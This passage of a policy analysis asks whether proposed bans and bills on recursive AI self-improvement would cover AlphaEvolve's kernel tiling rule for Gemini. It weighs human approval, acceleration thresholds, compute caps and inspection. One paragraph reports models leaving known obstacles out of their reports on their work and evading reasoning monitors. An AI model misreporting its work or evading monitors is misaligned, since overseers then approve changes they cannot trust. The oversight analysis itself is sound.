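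The cap on computing power would apply to the later Gemini as a whole. A cap low enough to stop frontier training would stop that model regardless of who had tuned its kernels. If the later Gemini stayed under the cap, the cap would not prohibit the tiling rule.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which reached the US Senate in March 2026, is aimed at data centres, as its title indicates. If a limit stops a company from adding data centres, the company has more reason to look for savings like AlphaEvolve's, which let it do more with the chips it has.

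### Monitoring and pacing

Some people who worry about automated AI research want to measure it or slow it down before anyone bans it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This description comes from Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

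The statement would not stop the tiling work, because it calls for the means to control the pace and doesn't set a limit. At most, AlphaEvolve falls within the statement's subject. The search that produced the tiling rule was "automated," even though the development of Gemini as a whole was not.

Whitesides, a Democrat, and his Republican colleague Pat Harrigan responded with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which contains no ban. The bill would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how AI systems "autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models". Evaluators could also ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work is completed without human review.

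Under this bill, Google could report the same AlphaEvolve project as fully reviewed or as almost entirely unreviewed, depending on how it counted the work. Engineers reviewed the tiling rule before it went into use, so Google could truthfully leave it out of a figure for unreviewed work. But nobody needed to read the thousands of candidates that a typical search produces, and choosing among them is most of the work. The bill partly addresses this by letting evaluators ask for the methods behind the estimates as well as the numbers.

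Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more definite proposal in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wants a deal with China that would include what LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes as a "speed limit on recursive self-improvement". LawAI, which studies AI law, explains recursive self-improvement as "the use of AI to automate AI development". This description is broad enough to include the tiling rule, since AlphaEvolve automated a small part of developing Gemini, and human approval of the rule doesn't change that. Google could argue that development isn't automated until AI does most of it.

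But a speed limit could cover the tiling rule without banning it. The rule's 1% saving is worth about three days of ordinary algorithmic progress, and almost any limit would leave room for that. The saving would count towards the total, along with everything else AI did for the next model. A speed limit therefore fits this case better than a ban does.

Some official and policy texts use "recursive self-improvement" in an equally broad sense or warn about it without forbidding anything. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, annotates a framework that reports early signs of it in current systems, "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI". AlphaEvolve easily meets that definition. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, the Chinese standards body TC260 sees a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that includes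 recursive self-improvement, and urges vigilance. A ban based on either description would cover far more than systems that rewrite themselves.

### A call that leaves the lines open

The Global Call for AI Red Lines instead left the details to governments. Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), urges governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026.

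The Global Call for AI Red Lines warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and that AI systems are getting more freedom to act. But according to Wikipedia's article on it, the call doesn't specify which red lines to set and only suggests some, such as bans on designing biological weapons, on mass surveillance and on AI systems that impersonate people. So it's not yet clear whether the call covers AlphaEvolve.

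Whether "red lines" would cover the tiling rule depends on how governments define them. If they copied the IDAIS wording, the obvious model, human approval would keep the rule legal. If they banned AI from helping to improve AI, the rule would probably be illegal, along with much of what laboratories already do, such as using AI to write training code, help design chips and produce training examples for other models. Governments would be tempted to avoid this by banning only fully autonomous improvement, but a laboratory could then comply by having an employee approve every change without reading it.

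### Which words decide the outcome

Neither the IDAIS red line nor the Rome Declaration covers AlphaEvolve. The red line doesn't apply because of human approval, and the Rome Declaration doesn't apply because the process isn't fully automated. These conditions matter more than the fact that the tiling rule is outside the system that found it, since the IDAIS scientists included new systems in their red line as well as the original one.

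Clauses about AI improving other AI are more likely to cover AlphaEvolve's work on its base models, and *A Narrow Path* probably does. But a short qualifier can exclude it. Casar's "instead of humans" has much the same effect as "without human approval", though it's less clear because it can apply to the whole model or to one task. Limits on efficiency research cover the tiling rule whether a person or an AI wrote it, but they also restrict many people who have never used AI in their work.

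Suppose Google could have got the tiling rule in different ways, but in every case the code is identical and the later Gemini trains 1% faster.

| How Google got the rule | IDAIS red line | *A Narrow Path* | Limit on efficiency research |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer wrote it | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A traditional autotuner found it | Not covered | Not covered, because people wrote the autotuner | Covered |
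| AlphaEvolve found it and engineers approved it | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| AlphaEvolve found it and deployed it automatically | Possibly covered | Probably covered | Covered |

Even automatic deployment might not cross the IDAIS line, because people would still decide to train the next Gemini. The effect on the next model is the same in every row, but only the limit on efficiency research depends on that effect. The other two proposals depend on how the improvement came about. That focus makes sense if the danger is losing control of an AI system, but much less sense if the danger is AI progress becoming too fast for anyone to check.

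The verdicts below apply to the tiling rule as it was actually adopted, with engineers' approval. The verdicts on the Human Control Over AI Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act are based on the sponsors' descriptions of those bills.

| Proposal | Status | Is the tiling rule covered? | Deciding words | Best contrary reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing statement | Scientists' statement | No | "approval" | Engineers approved a kernel, not a better AI |
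| Seoul ministerial statement | Governments' declaration, not binding | No; it names a risk | "without explicit human approval" | As for IDAIS |
| *Rome Declaration* | Assembly's declaration | No | "fully-automated" | The search itself ran automatically |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Planned US bill | Unclear | "recursively self-improve" | Covered if the line of Gemini models counts as one system |
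| *A Narrow Path* | Campaign group's plan | Probably | "improving" | Cheaper training is not a better AI |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, halt on AI developing AI | US bill | Unclear, probably not | "instead of humans" | AlphaEvolve did the engineers' task for them |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause | US bill | Yes in effect, if the later Gemini is advanced enough | "advanced" | Tuning a kernel is not developing a model |
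| Statement on Superintelligence | Public statement | No | "superintelligence" | "Development" includes every step towards it |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, Article I | Treaty draft | No | "seek" | Google is seeking superintelligence |
| MIRI's draft agreement, efficiency limit | Treaty draft | Yes | "efficiency" | Tiling leaves the number of operations unchanged |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | US bill | No ban, but Google might have to disclose it | "all" | Training code is one of Gemini's "own functions" |
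| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | US bill | No ban; may need reporting | "autonomously" | Engineers reviewed the result |
| Pacing the Frontier | Employees' statement | No ban | "automated" | The search falls within what the signatories want to pace |
| Amodei's speed limit | Proposal for a US–China deal | Counts towards the limit, by very little | "automate" | Development isn't automated until AI does most of it |
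| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Public campaign | Undecided | "red lines" | Governments could adopt a line on either side |

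## Where a ban could draw the line

A ban on self-improving AI needs a rule for telling forbidden improvements from permitted ones. The rule could depend on what the system changes, who decides to make the change, how much AI progress speeds up, or how much computing power goes into training. Four cases help to compare these lines:

- AlphaEvolve's tiling rule for the Gemini kernel
- a conventional autotuner, which times different block sizes and keeps the fastest
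- an engineer who uses a coding assistant to speed up some training code
- an agent that rewrites its own code, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does

How a ban should treat these cases depends on its purpose. Its supporters mainly fear that AI will improve faster than people can test it, or that a system will turn into something nobody has tested. The autotuner and the engineer pose neither danger, so a ban should allow both. It should cover the self-rewriting agent, at least when nobody checks the agent's edits. The tiling rule is harder to classify. Banning a 1% saving would be excessive, but ignoring it would be a mistake if hundreds more followed, so a good ban would permit such savings but require them to be counted.

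### By what the system changes

A narrow ban covers only changes to the system itself, meaning its weights, code or scaffold. It covers the self-rewriting agent and leaves out the autotuner and the tiling rule. It normally leaves out the engineer too, unless she is improving her coding assistant's own code.

A laboratory could easily get around this ban by running two agents that edit each other's code. Neither agent modifies itself, but after fifty rounds both may be very different from anything people tested. The ban would also cover trivial changes unless it set a minimum for what counts as a modification. For example, an assistant that keeps a file of tips for itself and reads it before each task has changed its own scaffold.

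A broader ban would also cover changes to training infrastructure. That would include the tiling rule, but also the autotuner and the engineer's work, because all three make training code faster. Restricting the ban to changes made by AI would exempt a simple autotuner, but not the work of the engineer, who uses an AI assistant.

Infrastructure is also rarely used only for training. The Borg rule frees capacity for all of Google's computing, and the XLA compiler translates many programs unrelated to language models. A ban that exempts shared tools like these would let a laboratory speed up its training by improving them, while a ban that includes them would prohibit an AI from making a general-purpose compiler faster.

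### By who decides

OpenAI draws its line at full autonomy. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a company post saying that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. The post makes any decision to go ahead depend on whether people can keep control. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI says automated AI research now runs under varying degrees of human oversight.

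A ban on self-modification without operator approval would permit the engineer with her assistant, and it would permit the tiling rule because Google's engineers decided to use it. It would cover an agent that puts its own edits into use. Strangely, it would also cover the autotuner, which may pick a setting and use it without approval. Drafters could exempt ordinary software, but some autotuners use a neural network to predict good settings, and those would probably count as AI.

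The rule's main weakness is that a person's approval makes the self-rewriting agent legal without changing the edits or the resulting agent. Whether that approval makes the agent any safer depends on what the person could find out beforehand.

### What an approval is worth

Google's scheduling rule is close to the best case, because it is a single line of arithmetic and an engineer can work out by hand which machine it will choose.

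The attention code is much harder to approve. A reviewer who only read AlphaEvolve's changes to the compiled code could easily have missed a mistake. Google had experts confirm that the code was correct for every possible input. That makes sense for one important kernel, but it would take too much work to do for every change an AI proposes.

Reading the code matters less when a bad proposal can't do much harm. An engineer can safely approve a tiling rule she doesn't understand, because at worst it slows the kernel down or stops it from running. Google's main protection here is that people chose beforehand which code AlphaEvolve could change. An agent that may edit its own scaffold has no such limit, so its operator has to understand the edits.

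Approval also gets weaker as the number of proposals grows. Suppose a laboratory adopts 200 AI-written changes a day, and each takes half an hour to review. Reviewing them takes 100 hours, a full day's work for about a dozen engineers. If the number of changes grows eightfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, each change gets less than four minutes. Eightfold growth is realistic, since the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge has grown about that much since 2024. The laboratory can then slow down to the speed of its reviewers, hire many more of them, or do what competition favours and let them approve changes they haven't read.

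Recent evidence suggests that reviewers would be unwise to rely on the AI's own account of what it did, even when they are busy. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's safety tests of two models that the company released in November. Both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. An engineer who relies on such a report may therefore approve a change without learning of a problem that should have stopped it.

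Laboratories can use other AI systems to do some of the monitoring, but this takes a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. AlphaEvolve would have to find around 18 improvements as large as the tiling rule to offset that. If the monitor is itself a language model, people also have to decide how far to trust it.

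Besides a person's signature, a law could require the laboratory to fix in advance which code the AI may change, prevent the AI from altering the tests, and record how long each review took and how many proposals the reviewers rejected. It could also require someone to approve the expected combined effect of all the changes on the next model, which a reviewer of a single kernel doesn't see. These conditions would make approval a real check, but they would also slow it down, and a laboratory racing its competitors would look for ways to avoid them.

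### By how much AI progress speeds up

A third kind of ban would apply only when AI has sped up AI development by more than a set amount, regardless of how the improvement came about. The leading laboratories already have thresholds like this in their safety policies, but crossing one triggers precautions rather than a ban.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines two levels that a ban could use as its line. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress "substantially" faster than historical rates, which the framework doesn't quantify. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. Google DeepMind expects the acceleration to come more from models built into larger workflows than from a model alone, and AlphaEvolve is such a workflow. The company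 may also use its own rate of progress as evidence, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

At either level, Google DeepMind recommends much tighter security for the model's weights. It also requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk work. Those deployment safeguards aren't a condition for developing the model further. Kavukcuoglu credits self-improvement with part of Gemini's recent progress but gives no figure, so outsiders can't tell how close Google is to the first level.

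OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has a category for AI self-improvement. A model counts as High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It counts as Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep that up for several months. OpenAI doesn't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development.

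OpenAI has now reported that one of its models reached the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Astra reached that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released outside the company. OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework in August, so this rating may use a different definition of High from the 2025 one.

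Anthropic's threshold is the easiest to put into numbers. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of outside notes on the company's safety policy, defines it as two years of progress in one year. The doubling has to come from AI, not from something else, such as buying more chips. In July 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold and was not close to replacing its research staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls the risk from automated research low and describes the model's effect on the company's progress as "in line with current trends".

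That last phrase is less reassuring than it sounds, because the current trend already includes a lot of help from AI. If METR was right to credit AI with about 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That is just short of the threshold, and the gap is well within the uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, harshly criticizes how Anthropic handled the question for its November model. One heading reads "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2", using Anthropic's name for the risk from automated research.

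The tiling rule, worth about three days of ordinary progress, is far below these levels. On top of its ordinary progress, Google would need about 110 such savings in a year to double its pace and about 440 to reach OpenAI's fivefold level.

An effect threshold has to apply to the total gain rather than to each change, because small gains add up. If a law exempted every change worth less than 2%, a laboratory could make 110 changes of 1% each and triple the efficiency of its training without breaking the law.

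The total gain from kernels alone is limited, though. If Google's training code now uses half of what its chips can do, perfect code would equal about 70 successive savings of 1%, which isn't enough to double the pace of progress for even one year. The objection is much stronger when the small gains also come from learning algorithms, training data and model design, where nobody knows the limit.

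An effect threshold also needs a fixed starting point. If AI progress gets 30% faster every year, after three years it will be about 2.2 times as fast as at the start, but a regulator who compares each year only with the previous one will never see more than a 30% increase.

A second difficulty is that regulators can measure acceleration only after it has happened. Suppose the wait for a new model starts at twelve months and halves each time. The pace first doubles after month 12, with the second model. If a regulator then needs a full year of data to confirm that the doubling is "sustained", that year ends at month 24, by which time the whole infinite series of models would have been released. Real progress will not be this extreme, but a twofold threshold could still come too late to be much use. A lower threshold would give more warning but also more false alarms.

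The effect line allows the autotuner and counts the tiling rule without banning it. It also allows a single engineer with an assistant, but covers thousands of such engineers together if they double a laboratory's pace. That is reasonable if the concern is speed, but the line gets self-rewriting agents wrong. The Darwin Gödel Machine doubled its score on a programming benchmark without noticeably speeding up AI development, so it would stay legal however much it had changed since people last tested it.

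### By how much computing power goes into training

A cap on training compute avoids all these questions because it limits the number of operations in a training run, whoever wrote the code. But that also makes it a poor ban on self-improvement, since none of the four cases uses more operations than before. The self-rewriting agent doesn't train its language model, so it could keep changing itself under any cap.

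A fixed cap also gets weaker over time if the computing power needed for a model of a given quality keeps falling. For a hypothetical treaty that allows 10²⁵ operations per training run, the table shows how many operations today's methods would need to match the best legal model of the future, and how low the cap would have to go to hold quality constant.

| Years after the treaty | Best legal model, if methods improve 3 times a year | Best legal model, if they improve 10 times a year | Cap that holds quality constant, at 3 times a year |
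|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

AlphaEvolve's tiling rule does not weaken a cap on training operations, because it leaves the number of operations unchanged. It would weaken a cap on chips or chip hours, which are easier to count than operations. Better learning algorithms weaken both kinds of cap.

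The simplest fix is a cap that falls on a schedule, say to a third of its previous level each year. But estimates of how much more efficient the whole training process becomes each year range from about 3.5 to 10 times. If the true rate is 10, the best legal model would still be trained with the equivalent of 3.3 times as much computing power each year as the year before. Regulators could instead measure progress by having a laboratory retrain a fixed reference model each year with the best methods available and counting the operations it takes. That only works if laboratories reveal their best methods, which are among their most valuable secrets.

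A falling cap also soon affects small users. If the cap starts at 10²⁵ operations and falls to a third of its value each year, it drops below 10²² in a little over six years. A hundred TPU v5p chips running at 40% of their full speed can do 10²² operations in about six days, so enforcing the treaty would by then require policing university laboratories and medium-sized companies.

Another approach is to cap the finished model's abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes a plan that would require developers to show that their safeguards work before passing each of a series of thresholds. One proposed measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. A better algorithm can't weaken a perplexity limit, because the limit applies to the finished model. But later stages of training can make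 a model much more capable without improving its text prediction, and a scaffold like AlphaEvolve lets a model do more without changing it. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests, and it leaves the exact threshold open.

### The lines compared

| Line | Tiling rule | Autotuner | Engineer with coding assistant | Self-rewriting agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the system itself | Allowed, but not counted | Rightly allowed | Rightly allowed, unless she is editing the assistant | Rightly covered |
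| Changes to training infrastructure too | Covered, which is too harsh | Wrongly covered, unless the ban is limited to AI | Wrongly covered | Rightly covered |
| Operator approval | Allowed, but not counted | Wrongly covered, unless the ban is limited to AI | Rightly allowed | Wrongly missed if someone approves edits without understanding them |
| Acceleration threshold | Allowed and counted | Rightly allowed | Allowed and counted | Wrongly missed if it doesn't speed up AI development |
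| Cap on training compute | Allowed, but not counted | Rightly allowed | Rightly allowed | Wrongly missed |

A ban that combined a rule against unsupervised self-editing (first row) with a threshold for total acceleration (fourth row) would treat all four cases correctly. The ban would still need a way to stop two agents from editing each other, and someone outside the laboratory would have to measure the acceleration.

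### What an inspector could observe

An inspector outside a data centre can estimate how many chips it holds and how much electricity it uses, but can detect almost nothing about the kernels it runs. The tiling rule shortens a 100-day training run by a day, and a delay from a broken cooling pump could easily hide that difference.

An on-site inspector could see from the chips' counters that the chips were spending less time idle. The inspector could then tell that somebody had improved the code, but not who. Reading the code wouldn't help much either, because a tiling rule from AlphaEvolve can look just like one from an engineer. Even if the two looked different, an engineer could read AlphaEvolve's rule and write her own version in an afternoon.

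Inspectors would have the best chance of detecting violations by examining a laboratory's records. AlphaEvolve stores its candidate programs with their scores, so a search leaves a much fuller history than an engineer's experiments usually do. A law could require laboratories to keep these histories, along with the prompts and the names of the people who approved the results, but a laboratory could delete them to hide a violation. Nearly everything the public knows about AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini comes from Google's own announcements, and Google would be very unlikely to announce such work if it were illegal.

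Measuring acceleration requires even more cooperation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For that review, Anthropic supplied an unpublished document containing an internal review and some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration. This access was useful, but Anthropic chose what to share. Other laboratories have allowed less. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 safety report with no outside evaluators. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, finds that Google's policy still relies on internal judgement.

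OpenAI has proposed international standards that would fill part of this gap. According to InfoCom, they include common measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, oversight rules that trigger an immediate review, and procedures for reporting incidents. OpenAI doesn't intend them as a licensing system or as compulsory checks before release, and each government would decide whether to write them into law. The standards would therefore define the numbers an inspector receives more clearly, without giving the inspector any new power to check them.

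Any Google Cloud customer has been able to buy AlphaEvolve since July 2026, so an inspector would have to watch far more than a few laboratories. Google's servers process the code that customers want to improve, so Google could in principle refuse requests that involve training large models. But those requests would be hard to identify, because a matrix multiplication looks much the same in a weather forecast as in a language model. Google would also be reading its competitors' training code and deciding which of them may use AlphaEvolve to speed it up. Customers who objected could run an open imitation of AlphaEvolve on their own machines.

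The compute cap is the easiest line to enforce, because large training runs need buildings full of chips, but it has the least to do with self-improvement.

### What a broad ban would cost

The argument against a broad ban is that most of AlphaEvolve's uses have nothing to do with training the next Gemini. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve improved a neural network for planning the flow of power through electricity grids, raising the share of problems for which the network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. It also cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%, and found quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. FM Logistic, a transport company, used it to improve its routes by 10.4%, which saves over 15,000 kilometres of driving a year. These are Google's own figures, but even if they are somewhat inaccurate, a ban on the tool itself would mean losing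 valuable uses.

A ban that covered only the use of AI to improve AI training, and not the tool itself, would still be too broad, although it would leave work on grids, genomes and delivery routes legal. Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, used AlphaEvolve to train its machine-learned force fields about four times as fast. These models predict how atoms push and pull on one another, and chemists use them to look for drugs and materials. As a percentage, this speed-up is far bigger than any Google has reported for training Gemini, but it brings nobody closer to superintelligence.

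So a sensible ban would apply only to the training of very large general models. Most of the benefits above would remain, but shared code would still complicate the ban, because the same kernel library can be used for both a force field and a Gemini model.

Energy savings are a weaker argument against a ban than they seem, because Google can use the 1% saving either to cut its electricity use or to train a slightly better Gemini. Unless Google promises not to reinvest the saving, opponents of a ban can't claim that it will both reduce electricity use and be harmless.

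A ban that covered the engineer and her assistant would most disrupt the laboratories' ordinary work, since AI now writes most of their code, and it would greatly slow the development of large models. Opponents see this as the best reason to reject such a ban, but many supporters want the slowdown. Those supporters are concerned about disruption to everybody else, and limiting the ban to the largest models would prevent most of that.
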